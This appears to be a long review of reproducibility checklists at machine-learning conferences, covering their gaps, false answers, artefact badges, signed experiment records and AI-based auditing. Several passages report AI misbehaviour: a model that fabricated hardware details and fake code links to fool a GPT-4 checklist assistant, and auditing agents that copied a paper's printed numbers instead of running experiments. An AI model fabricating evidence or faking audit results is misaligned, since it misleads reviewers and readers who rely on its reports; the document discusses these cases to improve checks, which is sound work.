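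Guidance on evaluating agents is still scattered across several documents. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, applies in part to agents. For problems specific to agents, such as the design of the harness and the restricted environment in which an agent runs, it refers evaluators to guidance from the US standards agency NIST and a protocol from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents.

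## The checklists item by item, and what they leave out

In 2018, Gundersen and colleagues proposed an author checklist in *On Reproducible AI*. They gave an example of how to document every item and encouraged reviewers of AAAI submissions to use the checklist. NeurIPS was the first of the five leading AI conferences to introduce a checklist, in 2019. Language-processing conferences followed in 2020 with a list built from *Show Your Work*, the 2019 paper on hyperparameter tuning. AAAI and IJCAI introduced theirs in 2021 and ICML in 2023, according to Coakley and colleagues. ICLR introduced only a guideline for an optional reproducibility statement, in 2022. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) described its own checklist in 2024.

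Conferences borrow heavily from one another's checklists. NeurIPS (2021) introduced a broader checklist with ideas and some exact wording from the earlier machine-learning reproducibility checklist, datasheets and other conferences' guidelines. ICML based its 2024 guidelines on the 2022 NeurIPS version. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main language-processing conferences, based its form largely on the 2021 version. Conferences also reuse their own wording. The opening items of AAAI's *Reproducibility Checklist* for 2023 reappear in its form for the January 2026 conference, including the misspelling "less-familiare readers". A gap in one form can therefore spread to others and last for years.

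### What the first forms covered

Coakley and colleagues compared the five conferences' forms with the seven items in their survey.

| Item | NeurIPS 2019 | AAAI 2021 | IJCAI 2021 | ICLR 2022 | ICML 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Open code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open datasets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dataset splits | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
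| Hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Software with versions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Experiment setup | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A "yes" means the form or guideline mentions the item, not that authors have to provide it. The dates are for each conference's first form, but the comparison links to the 2023 text for AAAI.

The table is a good guide to the history of the forms but is out of date. IJCAI covered all seven items in 2021, but its 2026 guidelines have no item on splits or software versions. The seven items are also too broad to show whether a form covers the details that matter most in a replication, such as how many trials the baseline got.

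### The forms in use for 2026

The next table compares four more recent forms with the records recommended in the earlier sections. It includes the guidance printed with each question, because the questions alone are often vague. The AAAI column uses the items AAAI (2025) published for its January 2026 conference.

| What to record | NeurIPS 2026 | AAAI 2026 | ACL Rolling Review | IJCAI 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
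| Dataset version | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Preprocessing | Instructions for preparing the data | Code | Description | No |
| Whether any step used the test data | No | No | Only for tuning | No |
| Split | Yes | No | Yes, with sizes | No |
| Final hyperparameters | Yes | Yes, for every model | Yes | Yes, for every model |
| Hyperparameter search | How authors chose the values | Number and range of values, selection criterion | Method and results | Number and range of values, selection criterion |
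| Trials given to the baseline | Not explicitly | Not explicitly | Not explicitly | Not explicitly |
| Code release | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Software versions | Yes, as part of the environment | Yes | For existing packages | No |
| Hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if running time matters |
| Seeds | No | Yes | No | No |
| Repeated runs | Error bars and what they measure | Number of runs, spread and significance tests | Error bars, and whether a score is a single run, a mean or a maximum | No |
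| Metric | No | Definition and reasons | Package and settings | No |

The NeurIPS checklist has 16 questions, but only five deal directly with repeating the experiments. Most of the others cover topics like ethics, licences and social impact. The guidance is more demanding than the questions. For code, authors should give the exact command and environment needed to reproduce the results, and scripts for both the new method and the baselines. If the scripts leave out some experiments, authors should state which ones and why. They should also say whether the whole project used more computing power than the published experiments, for example on failed attempts.

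AAAI's checklist has the most detailed questions about experiments. It is the only one of the four with a question about seeds, and it also calls for comments in the code that link each step of a new method to the paper. It has no question about the data split, although an undescribed split was one of the problems most closely linked to failure in the 2024 replication study. Authors who release all their code will usually reveal the split anyway, but those who don't can complete the form without mentioning it.

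ACL Rolling Review asks authors for the sizes of their splits and the results of their hyperparameter searches, including trials they stopped early. It also asks for a validation score alongside each test score, so that another team can check its own work without using the test set. But none of the form's 18 questions is about whether the authors will release their code. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* of 2021, a predecessor of the form, recommended that the final version of a paper include a link to downloadable code with all its dependencies.

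IJCAI's instructions are the hardest to follow. In its call for papers, IJCAI tells authors that they "must follow" the guidelines and checklist when they submit, but its *Reproducibility* page says that they aren't expected to submit the form. Reviewers use it to rate a paper as convincing, credible or irreproducible. For a "credible" rating, the page lists three statements about experiments that should be true, including that some code can't be released for reasons the authors give. For "convincing", it adds three more, including that all the code is in an appendix. No paper could meet both conditions if they were taken literally. IJCAI presumably means that authors need to give reasons only if they leave code out.

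### Penalties for missing and false answers

NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist before review. ACL Rolling Review does the same to submissions that "systematically fail" to give either a section number or a justification. AAAI's 2027 conference, which took submissions in July 2026, requires authors to upload the completed form separately, and reviewers can see it. IJCAI doesn't collect the form and has no penalty for leaving it blank.

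None of the four forms states a penalty for a false answer. At NeurIPS, a serious case might fall under the code of ethics, which tells authors to provide enough information to reproduce their results. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) lists withdrawing a paper's published status as one possible penalty for breaking that code. But it doesn't give false checklist answers as an example of a breach, so authors can't tell how much they risk.

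NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review both tell authors that a "no" with a good reason is acceptable, and NeurIPS reminds reviewers that it is typically not grounds for rejection. But NeurIPS also warns authors that reviewers will react badly to a "no" on two questions, whether the abstract matches the results and whether the paper discloses enough to reproduce them. The warning gives authors a reason to answer "yes" to the second question, which is the broadest reproducibility question on the form and the one where a false answer is hardest to spot.

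### What nearly every form misses

**The tuning of baselines.** Suppose the tweet team gave M twelve tuning trials and the baseline one. AAAI and IJCAI would require the team to list the final hyperparameters of both models. They also ask for the number and range of values tried "during development of the paper". A strict reader might apply this to both models, but the team could reasonably apply it only to M, the model it was developing. NeurIPS asks how authors chose their hyperparameters without specifying for which models. Its guidance on scripts for baselines helps a second team rerun the baseline, but a script with one fixed learning rate doesn't show whether anyone tried others. The question about total computing power doesn't require separate figures for M and the baseline.

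**The order of preprocessing steps.** AAAI asks for the preprocessing code, and ACL Rolling Review asks how authors preprocessed the data, but neither asks which steps came before the split. A team that selected its features on the whole dataset could truthfully answer "yes" to every question about preprocessing and still have the same kind of leakage as the textbook example. ACL Rolling Review comes closest to warning against this when it asks which data authors used to choose their hyperparameters and tells them not to use the test set except in special circumstances.

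**The scoring of results.** Current forms cover scoring better than the older lists did. AAAI asks for the code used to analyse the experiments as well as to run them, and NeurIPS asks for training and evaluation code in its handbook. ACL Rolling Review asks which implementation and settings authors used for packages such as ROUGE. For tests of language models, though, no form has a question about the exact prompt, the way a script extracts the answer, the evaluation harness or the dates on which the team used a commercial model. NeurIPS asks authors to describe any language model that is an important part of their method, but a team could satisfy that question by giving only the model's name and purpose.

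**Data collection.** ACL Rolling Review asks how authors recruited and paid annotators, what instructions they gave them and where the annotators came from. NeurIPS asks for the instructions and the pay. These questions apply when authors collect new labels. For an existing dataset like D, no checklist covers when its creators collected the tweets, or which tweets the team removed and how many. AAAI and IJCAI ask for a detailed description only of datasets that aren't public, so a team with a public dataset can satisfy them with a citation that doesn't identify the version.

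The forms also send authors to sources that may no longer exist. The 2026 NeurIPS guidance still recommends Papers with Code for looking up the licences of popular datasets, more than half a year after that website closed.

### How to complete an answer

A reviewer can learn from a bare "yes" only that the authors believe the information is in the paper. NeurIPS asks for one or two sentences of justification after every answer, and ACL Rolling Review asks for a section number after each "yes". These details are the most useful part of a completed form, because they let a reviewer go straight to the evidence. Authors also have to look for the evidence themselves, and they may discover, for example, that no section describes their data split.

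The tweet team might answer three of the NeurIPS questions as follows.

| Question, in short | Weak answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper give the splits, the hyperparameters and how the team chose them? | "Yes. The paper contains all necessary details." | "Yes. Section 4 links to the tweet identifiers for each split. Appendix B lists the final settings, all 12 trials of M and the one trial of the baseline." |
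| Are the data and code open? | "No. We will release everything after acceptance." | "No. The platform's terms don't allow us to share the tweets. The supplement has their identifiers, the cleaning script and all other code." |
| Does the paper report error bars? | "N/A." | "No. Three runs are too few for a reliable interval, so Section 5 gives all three scores." |

To answer the first question usefully, the team has to disclose that it hardly tuned its baseline. No form explicitly covers this, and disclosing it may lose the team some goodwill with reviewers. But reviewers who discover it themselves will probably trust the rest of the paper less.

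"Not applicable" should mean that the question can't apply to the study. The tweet team hired no annotators, so it can use this answer for questions about their pay. It can't use it for seeds, because M starts from random weights, or for error bars, because any experiment with a score could have them. NeurIPS makes the answer ambiguous by defining "N/A" as either "not applicable" or "not available", so authors could give it both when their study had no test set and when they lost the record of the one they used. Authors should use the justification to say which they mean.

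Many questions cover several things at once. If the tweet team reports its hyperparameters but has lost the list of test tweets, neither "yes" nor "no" is quite accurate for the first question in the table. AAAI allows "partial" for most of its questions, which solves the problem only if the authors explain which part is missing. On a form without that option, answering "no" and listing what the paper does contain is safer than answering "yes" and noting an exception that a reviewer may overlook.

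Authors should also check whether their checklist answers point to material that reviewers have to read. AAAI (2026), NeurIPS and IJCAI don't require reviewers to read supplementary material. Under AAAI's 2026 form, even the explanations of checklist answers went at the end of the technical appendix. The tweet team should therefore put the split, the number of runs and the amount of tuning in the main paper, where they take up three sentences, and keep the full tables for the appendix.

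AAAI's 2026 form has an item on whether authors will release their code upon publication, and a team could answer "yes" without having written a usable release. For 2027, AAAI tells reviewers not to treat such promises as evidence of reproducibility and to assume that anything missing from the submission will stay missing. This is sensible, since reviewers can't inspect code that doesn't exist yet. IJCAI still counts a promise of release upon acceptance towards its highest rating.

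### Two standards that ask for more

Researchers who use machine learning to study something else, such as disease or civil war, need to report more about their data than researchers who compare algorithms. If a method beats its baseline on a set of tweets, that is a finding about two methods. But if a political scientist uses the method to claim that public opinion has turned against a government, the claim also depends on whose tweets are in the set and whether they represent the public.

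REFORMS, the checklist that Kapoor and Narayanan helped to develop, is for research of this second kind. Its 32 items run from the goals of the study to the limits of its conclusions. In the section on leakage, authors explain how they kept the training and test data apart, how they dealt with duplicates and related samples, and why each feature is legitimate. Authors also report which data they excluded and justify their choice of baselines. These items cover several of the gaps in the conference forms. The political scientist would have had to consider, when filling in the leakage section, whether tweets by one person appear in both the training and test sets.

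TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a reporting standard for studies that develop or test models to predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome. It has 27 main items, many of them with several parts. Authors have to report when and where they collected the data, who was eligible, how they handled missing values and how they chose the number of patients. If they corrected for a rare outcome, for example with SMOTE, they should explain how and why. Even if the code has no errors, a doctor needs these details to judge whether the model will work on patients in another hospital.

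Neither standard would be a good replacement for the form at a machine-learning conference. Many of their items concern the population the data came from, which matters little to a paper about a faster optimiser. But the REFORMS questions on leakage apply to almost any experiment with a training set and a test set, so conferences could adopt them with few changes.

### Short lists or long ones

The best argument for a short list is that authors fill it in just before a deadline, often for several papers at once. Each extra question takes time from authors and reviewers, and people given a long form may start ticking "yes" without checking. Reuel and colleagues' objection to forms that authors fill in by hand also applies here. A short list also suits a field with many kinds of study, because fewer of its questions will be irrelevant to any one paper.

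An advantage of a long list is that each question can cover one thing. Authors may also respond better to specific prompts, as dataset creators did when an upload form had a field for a detail. When asked "Does the paper specify all the training details?", authors have to remember what "all" includes, which they don't have to do when asked "How many settings did you try for each baseline?"

The number of questions is a poor measure of the burden, though. The NeurIPS form has 16 questions, but authors also have to read several pages of guidance to follow it properly. AAAI's 2026 form has 28 items, grouped so that authors can skip the parts that don't apply. The tweet team would skip seven items about theory and answer 21. STAI-X, which checks the reproducibility of papers it accepts, limits the work by asking authors to consider only the figures and tables in the main text.

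A form like AAAI's, with sections that authors can skip, seems the better design, provided that each question requires a fact instead of a general assurance. An author can't answer a request for a number or a file by ticking "yes", and a reviewer can check the reply more easily. Even before conferences change their forms, authors can report the number of trials they gave the baseline and the other details that the forms leave out. For the tweet classifier, these would take about a paragraph.

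## Checking that checklist answers are true

Someone has to check the answers to even a well-worded checklist. At NeurIPS 2019, authors said on the checklist that they had provided code for about 40% of submissions. Pineau and colleagues compared these answers with the reviews and counted an answer as confirmed if at least one reviewer also reported seeing code. Reviewers confirmed 71.5% of the answers, so about 28% of all submissions had code that a reviewer noticed.

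The unconfirmed answers may still have been true. A reviewer in a hurry can miss a link, and NeurIPS expected code only with the final version of accepted papers, so some authors may have answered for code they planned to release. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) found from comments on later checklists that authors who intended to release their code after acceptance variously answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable". Some authors also wrote "no" when they meant that an item didn't apply.

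Other answers are harder to excuse. At NeurIPS 2019, authors claimed to describe how they ran their experiments in 89% of submissions and marked error bars as not applicable in 36%, so at least 25% of submissions must have had both answers. Almost any experiment with a score can have error bars, so many of these authors should have answered "no" instead of "not applicable".

Magnusson and colleagues, two of whom had helped to create the checklist they studied, analysed 10,405 completed forms from four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. Papers with more "yes" answers generally had a higher acceptance rate, but the 664 papers with "yes" for every item had a rate 3 to 10 percentage points below average, depending on the conference. Authors had to complete the form to submit a paper, and Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some ticked "yes" throughout just to meet this requirement.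 NAACL 2021 allowed blanks, and the 89 papers with entirely blank forms had an acceptance rate 24 percentage points below average.

Carelessness may not fully explain the all-"yes" papers. One item asked whether authors had described how they collected any new data, and authors who had collected none should have answered "not applicable". So an honest author could answer "yes" to everything only if the paper had new data, and papers with new data had an acceptance rate about five percentage points lower than the rest.

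Neither study compared the full set of answers with the papers. The studies give an error rate only for code, one of the easiest items to check, and Pineau and colleagues list the accuracy of the other answers as an open question.

### What reviewers look at

Asking reviewers to check the answers seems to require little extra work, because they already read the paper. In the NeurIPS 2019 survey, reviewers reported in 5,298 responses that code was available, but in only 2,255 that they had looked at it. In 1,315 of those, they said the code had helped with the review. At NeurIPS, 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful for judging a paper, while at two of the language-processing conferences, 77% found them at least somewhat useful. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because NeurIPS reviewers could also answer that they hadn't read the checklist.

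If the tweet team writes "Appendix B lists all 12 trials of M", a reviewer can quickly see whether the list is there, but not whether the team ran another 30 trials and left them out. Authors may also gain from a false "yes". Reviewers at NeurIPS 2019 gave higher scores to papers whose authors claimed to provide code, although these papers may have been better in other ways.

Publishing the completed forms would let readers check them too. Magnusson and colleagues recommend this, and also suggest giving authors an extra week after the paper deadline to finish the checklist, appendices and code. Both changes would take little effort, and the extra week would reduce the number of answers that are wrong only because the authors ran out of time.

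### Artefact evaluation and badges

At some computing conferences, a separate committee tries to install and use the code and data that authors submit, and gives a badge to papers that pass. López-Moreno and colleagues describe the five badges defined by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

| Badge | What it certifies | What it would mean for the tweet classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The artefacts are in permanent public storage | The code and tweet identifiers are in an archive |
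| Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | They are complete, documented and usable | The committee can train M and get a score |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable | They are also well structured and easy to reuse | Others can adapt the code to new tweets |
| Results Reproduced | Another team got the results with the authors' artefacts | A rerun gives about 91.3% |
| Results Replicated | Another team got the results without them | A reimplementation gives about 91.3% |

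Only the last two badges concern the published score. A paper can earn a "Functional" badge with code that works but gives 88%.

Artifact evaluation is usually voluntary and takes place after acceptance, so it rarely affects which papers a conference accepts. It works this way at OSDI 2026, a systems conference run by the computing association USENIX, and at a new conference on AI agents, according to ACM CAIS's *Artifact Evaluation*. *Artisan* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) says evaluation takes so much labour that committees do it only once and only for some papers. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026) cites research which found that committees often lack explicit criteria, so their decisions differ between reviewers, conferences and years.

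The evidence that committees improve what authors release is mixed. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) cites a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers from four leading security conferences. About 40% of the papers had artefacts, and 44% of those artefacts ran, so about 18% of all the papers had artefacts that ran. Introducing evaluation committees made no statistically significant difference to either rate. López-Moreno and colleagues cite other work in which artefacts were more likely to stay online if their papers had the "Available" badge. That badge takes the least work to award, because the committee only has to check where the files are.

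### The language-model assistant at NeurIPS 2024

A cheaper approach is to have a language model compare the checklist with the paper before submission. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) tested this with volunteer authors at NeurIPS 2024. For each of the 15 questions, a program sent GPT-4 the authors' answer and justification, the conference's guidelines and the text of the paper. The authors received written comments and one of two ratings, "no significant concerns" or "needs improvement". Reviewers did not see the results.

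Authors made 234 submissions to the assistant, covering 184 different papers. Of the 63 people who answered surveys both before and after using it, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change their paper or checklist. Of the 52 people who described problems, 20 said it was inaccurate, which was the most common complaint. It asked one author for more experimental details about a thought experiment. Another 14 found it too strict. Every submission got "needs improvement" on at least eight questions, and more than half got it on 12 or more, so the ratings would have been little use for picking out the false answers.

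Most of the changes that authors described were to the checklist form. Fourteen authors planned to write fuller justifications, six planned to add details about their experiments, data or computing, and only two said they would correct a wrong answer. Forty papers went through the assistant more than once. Between the first two attempts, authors changed at least one answer on 22 of these papers' forms and at least one justification on 39. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length, but a longer justification isn't necessarily more accurate.

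Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether authors could fool the assistant. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications in response to the assistant's comments, without changing the papers. After three rounds, scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications described hardware that the paper never mentioned or gave a made-up link to a code repository, and the assistant gave these full marks.

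GPT-4 was much weaker than today's models. A current model would probably detect that the hardware wasn't in the paper, and an agent could open the link. But no model can verify from the text alone whether the tweet team ran 12 trials. The assistant therefore works best as its designers intended, helping honest authors find omissions before they submit.

### AI agents that run the code

An agent can also run the code that authors say they have provided. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit of all 36 papers in the deployment at STAI-X 2026. The conference would not publish a paper in its proceedings until the authors had resolved any problems, so a false answer could delay publication.

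Authors filled in one row of a checklist for each figure or table of results in the main text. They gave the command that produces it, the expected output, the acceptable margin of error and the running time, and stated whether outsiders could reproduce it fully, partly or not at all. An agent then had up to 30 minutes per result to examine the code, run what it could and compare the output with the paper. A second agent reviewed the evidence and decided whether the authors needed to explain or repair anything. Human reviewers approved every request before it went out and also compared the figures by eye.

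The audit covered 133 results.

| Outcome of the run | No request to authors | Request to authors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code produced new output | 45 | 3 | 48 |
| The code did not produce new output | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| Total | 113 | 20 | 133 |

Most failed runs didn't lead to a request, often because a full run would have exceeded the audit's limits or because the authors had already disclosed the restriction. The auditors lacked the time or resources to fully reproduce 68 results, so the absence of a request doesn't mean a result is correct.

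The 20 requests concerned ten papers. Fourteen were about missing code, and nine of those were about a single paper. Its authors had listed several scripts as available on the checklist without including them, and they then supplied the scripts and corrected the checklist. All ten teams updated their code, and the reviewers eventually closed all 20 requests. In six cases the agent recommended closure after confirming that the missing code was now there, although nobody had fully reproduced the result.

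The audits needed modest computing resources. Running commands took 6.34 hours in total for the first audit. Dong and colleagues later repeated the audit on the ten papers with problems, using the authors' checklists. The repeated audits took a median of 40 minutes and used an average of about 25 million tokens per paper. They don't report how much time the authors and reviewers spent, which may matter more to a large conference.

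The repeats also show that the agents' judgements were inconsistent. In three audits of the same 39 results, they asked the authors to act on 22, 25 and 21. With blank checklists, they did so on 28, 29 and 27. This suggests that authors' explanations prevent some unnecessary requests, but they can also lead an agent away from a real problem. For one table, the authors' checklist said to rebuild it from saved results, and all three agents that had the checklist did so. An agent with a blank checklist checked the code that generated the data and found that it used a different threshold from the one in the paper. A dishonest author could use the same kind of instruction to hide an error, so a conference should run at least some audits without the authors' directions.

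Agents may also take shortcuts. Dong and colleagues cite a test on social-science papers in which agents that lacked the necessary files sometimes returned the numbers printed in the paper. Baek and Pradel's agent includes a check that results weren't copied from those already stored in the authors' repository. A conference that uses agents as auditors needs similar checks, because a copied number will appear to confirm the paper.

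### Checks after publication

People who try to reproduce a paper after publication have more time than reviewers and can test claims that a short audit can't. Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at ICLR 2018 to encourage such attempts. For the 2019 NeurIPS edition, participants from 73 institutions signed up to reproduce 173 of the 1,427 accepted papers (12%). Many participants were students doing a course project. Reviewers assessed 84 of the resulting reports, and the journal *ReScience* published a small selection. Pineau and colleagues declined to summarize the reports in a single reproducibility score, because most were more detailed than a "yes" or "no".

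The challenge became an official track at NeurIPS in 2026. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* calls this the first dedicated home for reproducibility research at a major machine-learning conference. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* has researchers present their accepted studies alongside papers from the other tracks. This gives replicators a publication that counts towards their careers, which they have often lacked. López-Moreno and colleagues object that such tracks select only a few papers and that readers of the original study may never find the replication.

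*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) proposes a conference track for work that challenges published papers. It argues that flawed papers waste the time of researchers who build on them, and gives the example of an ICML 2022 paper on privacy that won an outstanding-paper award before other researchers publicly contested it. Checklist answers would not necessarily have revealed a disputed claim of that kind.

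AI agents have made checks after publication much cheaper. In the ICML 2026 challenge, Hugging Face offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who applied. Abid reports that the automated judge found at least one false or contested claim in 23% of the 2,226 papers examined. This doesn't mean that 23% of the papers were wrong. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers had to withdraw one finding of error because the replicators had compared running times in different units. A public accusation based on an agent's mistake can harm an honest author, so authors should have a chance to reply before the accusation is published.

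López-Moreno and colleagues want journals and conference proceedings to collect such checks and attach them to the original paper. Any outside team could submit a report with its code, and reviewers would decide whether it earned a "Reproduced" or "Replicated" badge. Reviewers would also assess failed attempts, and the original authors could respond before the journal linked a negative report to the paper. As a pilot, a journal could invite checks of five to ten papers over six months.

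One objection is that editors would have more work and some teams might fabricate reports to collect badges. López-Moreno and colleagues reply that the outside teams would do most of the work and that journals could investigate a team if its badge later proved unjustified. The limit of one badge of each type per paper is a bigger weakness. It spreads effort over more papers but removes the reward for a second successful check, which matters because teams in the ICML challenge often disagreed about the same paper.

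### Records that authors can't change later

Keita and Homan argue that none of these checks shows whether the numbers in a paper came from the experiment it describes. An author can invent a table, tick "yes" on the checklist and submit code that runs. They propose that conferences require a signed record of each experiment, which the author can't alter or disown afterwards. They have built a program for this, called K-Veritas.

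The tweet team would put a short K-Veritas command in front of its usual training command. While M trains, the program saves everything the training script prints, computes hashes of the source files, and measures the use of the processor, memory and graphics card every second. At the end it combines all this into a record, R, and sends only a hash of R to an independent service. The service returns a signature:

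σ = Sign(Hash(R))

The service makes the signature with a secret key that the team never has, and anyone can check it with a public key. If the team later changes the recorded score from 91.3% to 93.1%, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches. The tweets never leave the team's computer. The record also counts all runs made under the program, including failed ones, so it could support the team's claim of 12 trials. It can't count runs made without the program.

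The main objection is that a signature shows what a script printed, but not that the number is right. If leakage inflates M's score, the team will still get a valid signature for it. A dishonest team could also write a script that trains a real model and then prints a better score. Keita and Homan acknowledge these limits but reply that cheating would at least require real computation, whereas now it takes only a text editor. They also suggest that faking a demanding run takes most of the work of real research. That seems too optimistic, since a dishonest team could train an ordinary baseline once and print any score. K-Veritas also saves the source files that ran, which is a better safeguard because a reader might spot the false number in the code.

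The signing service would also have considerable power if conferences required signatures, and anyone who stole its key could sign false records. Keita and Homan therefore want several independent services. They propose starting with voluntary records and estimate that requiring them for all experimental papers would take three to eight years.

### Checks that don't need the full code

Hicsonmez and colleagues want conferences to check the training logs, predictions and scoring scripts that authors can often share even when they can't release all their code. Reviewers would first check that the logs for the main experiments match the paper. Once conferences had adopted that step, reviewers would also run the scoring script on the predictions and compare the result with the published number. The conference would publish a rating of consistent, inconclusive, inconsistent or unavailable for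 each check.

For the tweet classifier, the reviewer would need only the predicted and correct labels for 960 test tweets. Hicsonmez and colleagues asked five experienced reviewers to try the procedure on two scripts. Checking the scoring took about five minutes for a short script and 45 to 60 minutes for a longer one with a custom metric. Those times exclude checking the logs, and five people are too few for a reliable estimate. Still, one reviewer per paper could do the work, and it would reveal scoring or copying mistakes that a checklist can't.

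Authors could ask for an exemption if, for example, their data were private or a benchmark kept its test labels secret. If authors promised to release code after acceptance, a reviewer would check before the conference opened that the link led to the expected software. This would deal with one of the most common ambiguities in checklist answers with very little effort, though nobody would check that the code was complete.

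The main objection is that authors could forge the logs or the predictions, but Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that their system would make fraud harder and less excusable. Keita and Homan's signatures could make some forgeries harder still. If the signed record included a hash of the file of M's predictions, the team couldn't replace that file after the run without invalidating the signature, and a reviewer could recompute the score from it.

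## Whether checklists improve reporting and reproducibility

Even if every author answered honestly, a checklist would be worth the effort only if it had some effect, such as leading authors to report more, helping reviewers judge papers, or making results easier to replicate. Each effect needs its own evidence, because authors can add details that reviewers don't read and other teams don't need to replicate the results.

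The idea came partly from other professions. Pineau and colleagues cite pilots' pre-flight checks and a surgical safety checklist that significantly reduced deaths and complications. But pilots and surgeons use their checklists while they can still fix what is missing. The tweet team fills in its form when it submits the paper, which is too late to record the seeds of runs it has already finished.

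### Reporting before and after the first forms

Fewer than half of the final papers at NeurIPS 2018 came with code. In 2019, when authors had to complete the checklist to submit a paper, the figure was 74.4%. NeurIPS introduced its code policy in the same year, so we can't tell how much of the increase, if any, came from the checklist. A code policy may be enough on its own. In 2019, ICML had not yet adopted the checklist, but it encouraged authors to submit code and told them that this would count in the decision, and 67% of its final papers had code.

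The 2018 figure isn't a true pre-checklist baseline either, because NeurIPS had already tried an early version of the checklist on that year's accepted papers. Submissions also grew by 39% between the two years, so some of the authors were different. Pineau and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence of an effect on the quality of papers.

Magnusson and colleagues compared authors' checklist answers for papers accepted at language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021 with the 50 EMNLP 2018 papers that Dodge and colleagues had checked by hand. Of the ten items that appear in both sets, eight had higher reporting rates after the checklist was introduced.

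The earlier and later rates are hard to compare because the earlier ones come from people who read the papers and the later ones from authors describing their own work. Authors said that 46% of all submissions linked to code, but Magnusson and colleagues estimate that the true rate may have been about 33%, if unconfirmed answers were as common as at NeurIPS 2019. If the true rate was 33% in both 2018 and 2021, comparing a hand count from 2018 with authors' answers from 2021 would show a false rise of 13 points.

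Another bias works in the opposite direction. The 2018 sample contained only papers with experimental results, so fewer items would have been irrelevant to them. The sample is also small, so the 14% rate for naming the search strategy, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 26%.

Checking 50 papers from 2021 by the same rules would allow a fairer comparison. Kjensmo needed 10 to 12 minutes per paper, so this would take about ten hours, though a sample this small would reveal only large changes.

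Magnusson and colleagues also conclude that reporting stagnated after the initial rise. Apart from changes caused by new wording, no item differed by more than 6.6 points between any two of the four conferences, and the largest average difference was 2.2 points. But the four conferences span only about a year. In the survey of 56,800 machine-learning papers, the seven items have improved by an average of about 2.5 points a year since 2019. Improvement at that pace would hardly show in one year of authors' answers.

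### Effects on reviewers

Reviewers at the language-processing conferences found the checklist answers useful more often than NeurIPS reviewers did. At NAACL and ACL in 2021, 59.9% found the answers only somewhat useful, 17.0% very useful and 23.2% not useful. The form probably caused some of the dissatisfaction because it didn't suit every paper. In the track for linguistic theory and psycholinguistics, authors marked 33.7% of items as not applicable, almost 15 percentage points above the average for all tracks.

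Pineau and colleagues found that reviewers who called the checklist useful gave papers higher scores, and they take this as a sign that it helps both reviewers and authors. But a reviewer who likes a clearly written paper will probably like its checklist too, so calling the checklist useful doesn't mean it helped the reviewer judge the paper better.

The link between checklist answers and acceptance is weak. Across all items at the language-processing conferences, papers with a "yes" answer had an acceptance rate 0.9 percentage points above average, and those with a "no" had one 0.7 points below. Magnusson and colleagues also report that the number of "yes" answers accounts for about half of the variation in acceptance rates (r² = 0.53), but this figure appears to describe the average rates of groups of papers with the same number of "yes" answers. Averaging removes most of the differences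 between individual papers, so the figure doesn't mean that the checklist predicts half of the decisions.

Code had the largest effect on how reproducible reviewers thought a paper was. On a scale from 1 to 5, papers whose authors claimed to link to code scored 0.30 higher than those whose authors did not. The two groups had nearly the same acceptance rate, though, so reviewers seem to value code but not to favor papers for it when deciding what to accept. Reviewers were also fairly tolerant of serious gaps. They accepted 28.9% of papers whose authors collected new data but neither shared it nor described how they collected it, compared with 39.4% of all papers.

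A conference could test whether its checklist helps reviewers notice omissions by hiding it from a random half of them and comparing how many omissions each half noticed. NeurIPS has experimented on its reviewing before. In 2014, it had two groups of reviewers independently assess the same tenth of submissions, and the groups disagreed about 25.9% of those papers.

### Trends at five conferences

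Coakley and colleagues avoided the problem of self-reports by having the same model score papers from before and after the checklists. For each of seven items at each of five conferences, they fitted one straight line to the yearly documentation rates before the conference introduced its checklist and another to the rates afterwards. They reasoned that an effective checklist would make the second line steeper.

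The second line was steeper in 15 of the 35 cases. If each case were equally likely to go either way, 15 or more would be steeper 84% of the time (p = 0.84). Meeting the usual 5% threshold would have required at least 23. Coakley and colleagues conclude that documentation was already improving and that there is no evidence the checklists sped this up.

Hardware was the exception, with a steeper slope at all five conferences. The table compares its slopes with those for open code, in percentage points a year.

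| Conference and first year of its form | Code, before | Code, after | Hardware, before | Hardware, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2019 | 5.04 | 4.91 | 0.81 | 11.74 |
| AAAI, 2021 | 4.47 | 4.42 | 1.05 | 1.92 |
| IJCAI, 2021 | 4.80 | 5.20 | −0.34 | 1.23 |
| ICLR, 2022 | 4.92 | 0.00 | 1.62 | 2.17 |
| ICML, 2023 | 5.67 | 1.42 | 1.56 | 7.35 |

Code sharing was rising by about five percentage points a year at every conference before that conference introduced a checklist, which is strong evidence that checklists did not start the trend. But the test could easily miss a real effect.

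The biggest problem is that the test compares only slopes. Suppose 50% of papers report an item every year until a conference introduces its form, and 70% do every year afterwards. The form has raised reporting by 20 percentage points, but both lines are flat, so the test would show no improvement. Magnusson and colleagues describe this pattern, an initial rise followed by a plateau.

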